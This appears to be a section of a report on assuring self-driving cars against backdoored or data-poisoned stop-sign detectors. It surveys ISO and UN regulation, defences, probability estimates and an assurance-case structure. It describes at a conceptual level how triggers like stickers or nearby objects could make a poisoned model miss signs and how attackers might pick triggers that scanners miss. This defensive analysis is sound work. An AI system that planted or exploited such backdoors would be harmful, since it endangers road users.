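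## How can a manufacturer show that the risk is acceptably low?

A manufacturer can't prove that a sign-reading model has no backdoor, so it has to argue that the remaining risk is low enough to accept. Engineers do this with an assurance case (many regulators call it a safety case), which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Several standards describe what the evidence should cover, but most deal with particular causes of failure, and a backdoor doesn't fit neatly under any one standard.

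### Where a backdoor falls in the standards

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a chip that corrupts a number or software that contains a programmer's mistake. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. A higher rating requires stricter design and testing. A backdoored model can miss a sign even when the hardware works and the code has no bugs. An engineer could call the backdoor a development fault, but ISO 26262 leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity engineering.

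ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a detector that misses a sign in low sun. The standard requires engineers to search for "triggering conditions", the circumstances that set off such failures, including ones nobody has thought of yet. A backdoor's trigger looks just like a triggering condition, but ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats.

A planted backdoor falls under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard. Engineers list what needs protection, work out how someone could attack it, and rate the possible harm and the feasibility of each attack. They then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. The standard applies to vehicle electronics and software in general, so the engineers have to add training images, labels and pretrained weights to the list themselves. If they list only the car's computers, network connections and keys, even a thorough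 analysis could leave out the dataset.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the two safety standards to AI. It treats a dataset as a product with its own requirements and checks, and some of the resulting records would also help against data poisoning. However, its scope is inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and a check designed to find accidental errors can miss deliberate tampering. For example, a carmaker that accepts any dataset with fewer than 0.5% wrong labels could accept one in which all the wrong labels are on stop signs beside the same kind of banner.

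UL 4600 covers the whole assurance case for an autonomous vehicle. It has long lists of topics the case must address, including machine learning and security, but sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular technology. This makes it the most natural standard for combining the safety and security evidence.

Without such a link, three teams could each review a missed stop sign and overlook a backdoor. The functional safety engineers find no fault, because the hardware works and the weights in the car match the released version. The cybersecurity engineers find no break-in, because the last update had a valid signature. The engineers who handle performance limits see a detector that failed on a sign with an unusual object beside it, which is a common problem. They would probably add pictures of such signs to the training data. That might stop the detector from responding to this object, but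 nobody would have investigated how the weakness got there. A simple remedy is to also send the security team any repeated miss linked to a specific object.

### UN Regulation 155 and data poisoning

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where governments agree on international vehicle rules. In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority has to approve each type of vehicle under these rules before the manufacturer can sell it.

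The cybersecurity rule is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which EU law has applied to all new cars since July 2024. A carmaker needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity and must renew the certificate at least every three years. For each type of vehicle, it must assess the risks, including those from suppliers, and report at least once a year on new attacks and whether its defences still work. The car must also provide data for investigating attacks.

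Regulation 155 never mentions training data or poisoned models. It lists "backdoors" among its threats, but only as a way of breaking into a company's servers. The entries closest to poisoning are staff who abuse their access to servers, software that someone manipulates before an update, and hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack". For this last threat, the listed countermeasure is to follow cybersecurity best practice when developing hardware and software.

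Carmakers also have to consider any other relevant risk, so the regulation covers data poisoning. But nothing on the list would prompt an engineer to think of it. Approval authorities might not catch the omission either. They check documents, then test a sample of the security measures, concentrating on the risks the carmaker rated as high. A carmaker that rated data poisoning as low might never have to demonstrate its defences.

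### The new rules for automated driving

An earlier UN rule, Regulation 157, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, where stop signs hardly matter. On 24 June 2026 the UN forum voted for much broader rules that cover fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible tests, continuous monitoring and a data recorder. The automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

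That benchmark helps in judging a backdoor. A competent driver stops at a stop sign with a sticker on it, so a car that drives through falls short of the benchmark at that junction, even if its average record is excellent.

The rules exist in two versions. One, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States. The regulation doesn't bind drivers or manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start adopting some or all of such a regulation into its own law, or to give notice of why it can't.

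UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty under which countries recognise one another's approvals. It is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. (UN News had expected the new rules to enter into force about a month after the vote.)

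Both versions make the assurance case central. In UN meeting reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explains that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This approach is fairly well suited to addressing backdoors, because a backdoored model can easily pass a fixed test. It also relies heavily on the assessor, who has to notice if the case omits data poisoning.

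UN experts are still working on official guidance that could help. One proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would make manufacturers report when they identify a cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit, not only when someone has compromised one. Under that wording, a carmaker that found a backdoor in its sign-reading model might have to report it before any car had missed a sign. GlobalAutoRegs says the experts also plan at least two rounds of amendments to the rules themselves, with final drafts due by January 2029.

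### European and American law

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026, sets the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The EU approval system also includes many UN regulations, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules (European Commission, 2025).

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. The article doesn't apply directly to cars, which remain under vehicle law, but the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. A carmaker therefore can't assume that a vehicle with EU approval has met Article 15.

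In the United States, no federal authority approves a car before sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment and crash protection. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a review of how 81 of those standards apply to new designs, particularly automated vehicles. NHTSA has also proposed to stop requiring a gear display in automated vehicles that have no manual controls. Changes like these remove obstacles to new designs but don't add a test of whether a car can recognize a stop sign.

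Federal power is stronger after sale. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA and fix the vehicles for free, and NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses. This applies even if the defect has not caused a crash. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers showed that they could take control of a Jeep over the internet. A confirmed backdoor that made cars run stop signs would be at least as good a reason for a recall.

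NHTSA still has to find out about the problem. It requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated and driver-assistance systems, and is seeking approval to continue a streamlined version of this requirement for three years. A car that runs a stop sign without hitting anything may not appear in those reports.

### The limits of known defences

Neither the UN rules nor US law specifies how much confidence a carmaker should place in a backdoor scan. The best official source on this question is the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which is voluntary guidance. Much like the scanning research, it reports that most defences were built for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns, and that cleaning the training data works less well against stealthy attackers. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that stronger defences need more research.

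In a press release on an earlier edition, NIST said more bluntly that developers have no foolproof defence against poisoning and similar attacks.

A few defences come with mathematical guarantees. In one type, the defender splits the training images into separate groups, trains a model on each group and lets the models vote. A poisoned image can affect only the model trained on its group. Suppose 100 models vote on a stop sign, with 80 for "stop" and 20 for "speed limit". An attacker would have to change 30 votes to force a tie, so the correct result is safe against up to 29 poisoned images.

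This guarantee is too small for many of the attacks in earlier sections. An attacker who poisons 1% of 100,000 images has 1,000 poisoned images, enough to reach all 100 groups. Each model also learns from only a hundredth of the data, which would probably make it worse at reading signs. And if all the models start from the same backdoored pretrained weights, splitting the images doesn't help.

Vassilev and colleagues deliberately do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because it depends on the application. A carmaker can cite their taxonomy to show that it considered the right attacks and used recognised defences, but it must justify its own risk threshold.

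### An assurance case for stop signs

The manufacturer needs to show that the probability of a hidden trigger making the vehicle pass a stop sign is acceptably low, and to define each part of that claim. "The vehicle" means a particular model with particular software, in its operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is meant to work in). "Pass" could mean crossing the stop line without stopping. The definition of "acceptably low" should include a limit for the worst junction as well as for the whole fleet, because an attacker can choose the junction.

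Four smaller claims can support this one.

**The supply chain is trustworthy.** The carmaker claims that it knows where the images, labels, code and starting weights came from, and that no one person could have changed them unnoticed. Its evidence would include provenance records, signed files, independent relabelling, access logs and a repeated training run. Suppliers should provide the same evidence for their work, and their contracts should let the carmaker inspect it.

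The strongest objection to this evidence is that the data could be poisoned even if the records are accurate. A supplier may have bought images from someone else without checking them, and malicious edits by an insider with permission to change labels would look like ordinary work in the logs. Keeping these records makes an attack harder to carry out and easier to trace, but can't rule one out.

**Screening would probably have found a common kind of backdoor.** Engineers can test this claim, though it is weaker than saying that the model has no backdoor. A separate team could plant harmless backdoors in some copies of the model, mix them with clean copies, and give them all to the people who run the scanners. If the scanners found all 30 planted backdoors, the rule of three would put their miss rate below about 10% for backdoors of those kinds. The clean copies would show how often the scanners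 raise false alarms on this design.

The main objection is that a real attacker wouldn't choose from the test team's list. Someone who knows that carmakers scan for small patches could use an arrangement of objects as the trigger instead. Cryptographers have also shown that some backdoors could escape any practical scan.

**Independent safeguards stop the car when the detector misses a sign.** Engineers can test this without knowing the trigger. In a simulator or on a test track, they delete the stop sign from the detector's output for the whole approach and check whether the car still stops. They repeat the test with the stop sign changed to a speed limit sign, to simulate a misclassification attack. If the car stops in all 3,000 forced misses, the engineers can be 95% confident that the safeguards fail in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such misses, for the mix of junctions tested.

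This is probably the most valuable evidence in the case, because the result doesn't depend on whether the trigger is a sticker, a glowing mark or an umbrella. But a real backdoor might affect more than the detector's output. If one network finds both the signs and the lines on the road, the trigger could hide both, and the test removed only the sign. Engineers should therefore also delete everything else that comes from the same network or the same training data. Results for mapped signs shouldn't count as evidence that the car will stop for school buses or road workers' paddles, which no map contains. In an end-to-end system with no list of signs, engineers would have to edit the sign out of the camera images instead.

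**The company would notice an attack and respond quickly.** A car may not save the images when it misses a sign, because its detector registers no error. For permanent signs, the company can rely on the cars' reports of mismatches between the map and the detector. It could run a drill by adding false reports from one junction and measuring how long its staff take to notice them, restrict the cars there and install a safe model. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, which could help engineers trace an attack to the training images that caused it.

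Monitoring can limit repeated harm but may come too late for the first victim. An attacker who uses a trigger once, against one car, might leave no pattern to find. Returning to an earlier software version fails if the backdoor was in the original pretrained weights, since every version would have it. The manufacturer should keep a fallback model that doesn't share those weights, or be ready to take the cars off the road.

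The carmaker shouldn't treat these claims as four independent barriers and multiply their failure rates, because a dishonest supplier could both poison the images and give false information to the scanning team. A better check is to assume one claim is wrong and see whether the others still keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards are weak, for instance, the case depends on there being no backdoor, and the evidence for that is limited.

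### Can anyone put a probability on an attack?

The claim depends on a probability, and people who assess risk disagree about whether a deliberate act can meaningfully be given one. Random failures are easier to quantify. For its most demanding safety level, ISO 26262 recommends a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation. It sets no such target for design mistakes and instead requires more careful working methods. Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate how feasible an attack is, using factors such as the time, expertise and equipment it needs. This rating is a judgement of difficulty and doesn't give the probability of an attack, because a feasible attack may never happen if nobody wants to carry it out.

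The case for using probabilities is that the company has to decide whether to release the car anyway. Releasing it means accepting some level of risk, and an explicit estimate lets other people challenge that level. Estimates also help the company compare spending on scanners with spending on maps. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) discusses the same problem for terrorism and treats expert probability estimates as one useful tool among several.

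Brown and Cox (2011) argue against this in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Attackers study their options before acting and may know things that the defender doesn't. Even a well-calibrated expert can therefore give a probability that is reasonable given the defender's information but predicts the attacker's actions poorly. Publishing the estimate could even help the attacker find the option that the defender considers unlikely.

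A scan result shows how much depends on the attacker. Suppose an expert thinks that 1 supplied model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner from the earlier false-alarm example (94% detection, 6% false alarms) finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a backdoor falls to

(0.001 × 0.06) / (0.001 × 0.06 + 0.999 × 0.94)

which is about 1 in 16,000. But if the attacker chose a kind of trigger that the scanner finds only 20% of the time, the probability is still about 1 in 1,200. And if the expert had started from 1 in 10, because the supplier had recently had a break-in, even the better scanner would leave it at about 1 in 140. The arithmetic is sound each time, but there are no good data for the starting probability or for the attacker's choice.

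A carmaker can avoid much of this problem by assuming the attack and estimating what happens next. Suppose the model has a backdoor and someone puts the trigger on one stop sign, which 200 of the company's cars approach each day. If the detector misses the sign on 62% of approaches, and the safeguards fail in 1% of those misses, then

200 × 0.62 × 0.01 = 1.24

cars a day would drive through. In a fleet that passes 300,000 stop signs a day, this is only about 1 approach in 240,000, so it could easily disappear in an average. At the junction itself, it is an obvious danger. If the sign were temporary and the safeguards failed half the time, 62 cars a day would drive through.

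Engineers can measure most of the numbers in this calculation, and the company can act on them without agreeing on how likely an attack is. But the company can't decide how much to spend from this calculation alone, because money spent preventing an attack that would never happen is wasted. It also needs to estimate the likelihood of an attack. It should give that estimate as a range, with reasons, and check whether its decision changes across the range. A single precise figure for the overall risk would hide that this estimate is the weakest part of the argument.

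### When an update reopens the case

The case applies to one version of the software, which carmakers change often. Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer must notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance or the documents behind its approval. The authority can accept the change or ask for more assessment and testing. A separate rule, UN Regulation 156, covers software updates. It applies whether or not machine learning produced the software, according to slides published by the ITU (2021), the UN's telecommunications agency. If an update is relevant to the vehicle's approval, the software gets a new identification number.

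Draft UN guidance on AI, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, recommends that AI updates should not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. Engineers could reasonably say that retraining a detector doesn't change it "significantly" if its structure and inputs stay the same and its accuracy improves slightly. But the retrained detector has new weights, learned from perhaps a million new images, any of which someone could have poisoned, so a backdoor scan of the old weights can't show that the new ones are clean.

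The carmaker should therefore decide in advance which events will require it to reassess which parts of the safety case, rather than leave that decision to the team that wants to release the update. Some of these events happen outside the company and involve no change to the software.

| Event | What to reassess |
|---|---|
| The company retrains or fine-tunes the sign-reading model | The new data and code, all scans, and the forced-miss tests |
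| A new supplier provides images, labels or weights | The supply chain, the scans, and whether any backup detector now shares that supplier |
| The tracker, planner or map software changes, but the model stays the same | The forced-miss tests |
| The cars start driving in a new city or in new weather | Map coverage, the forced-miss tests, and the monitoring |
| A supplier discloses a break-in or a dishonest employee | Everything it delivered since the earliest possible date of the tampering |
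| Researchers publish a new kind of trigger or a way past a scanner | The scans, using newly planted test backdoors |
| Several cars miss the same sign, or signs near the same kind of object | The whole case, with the cars restricted in the meantime |
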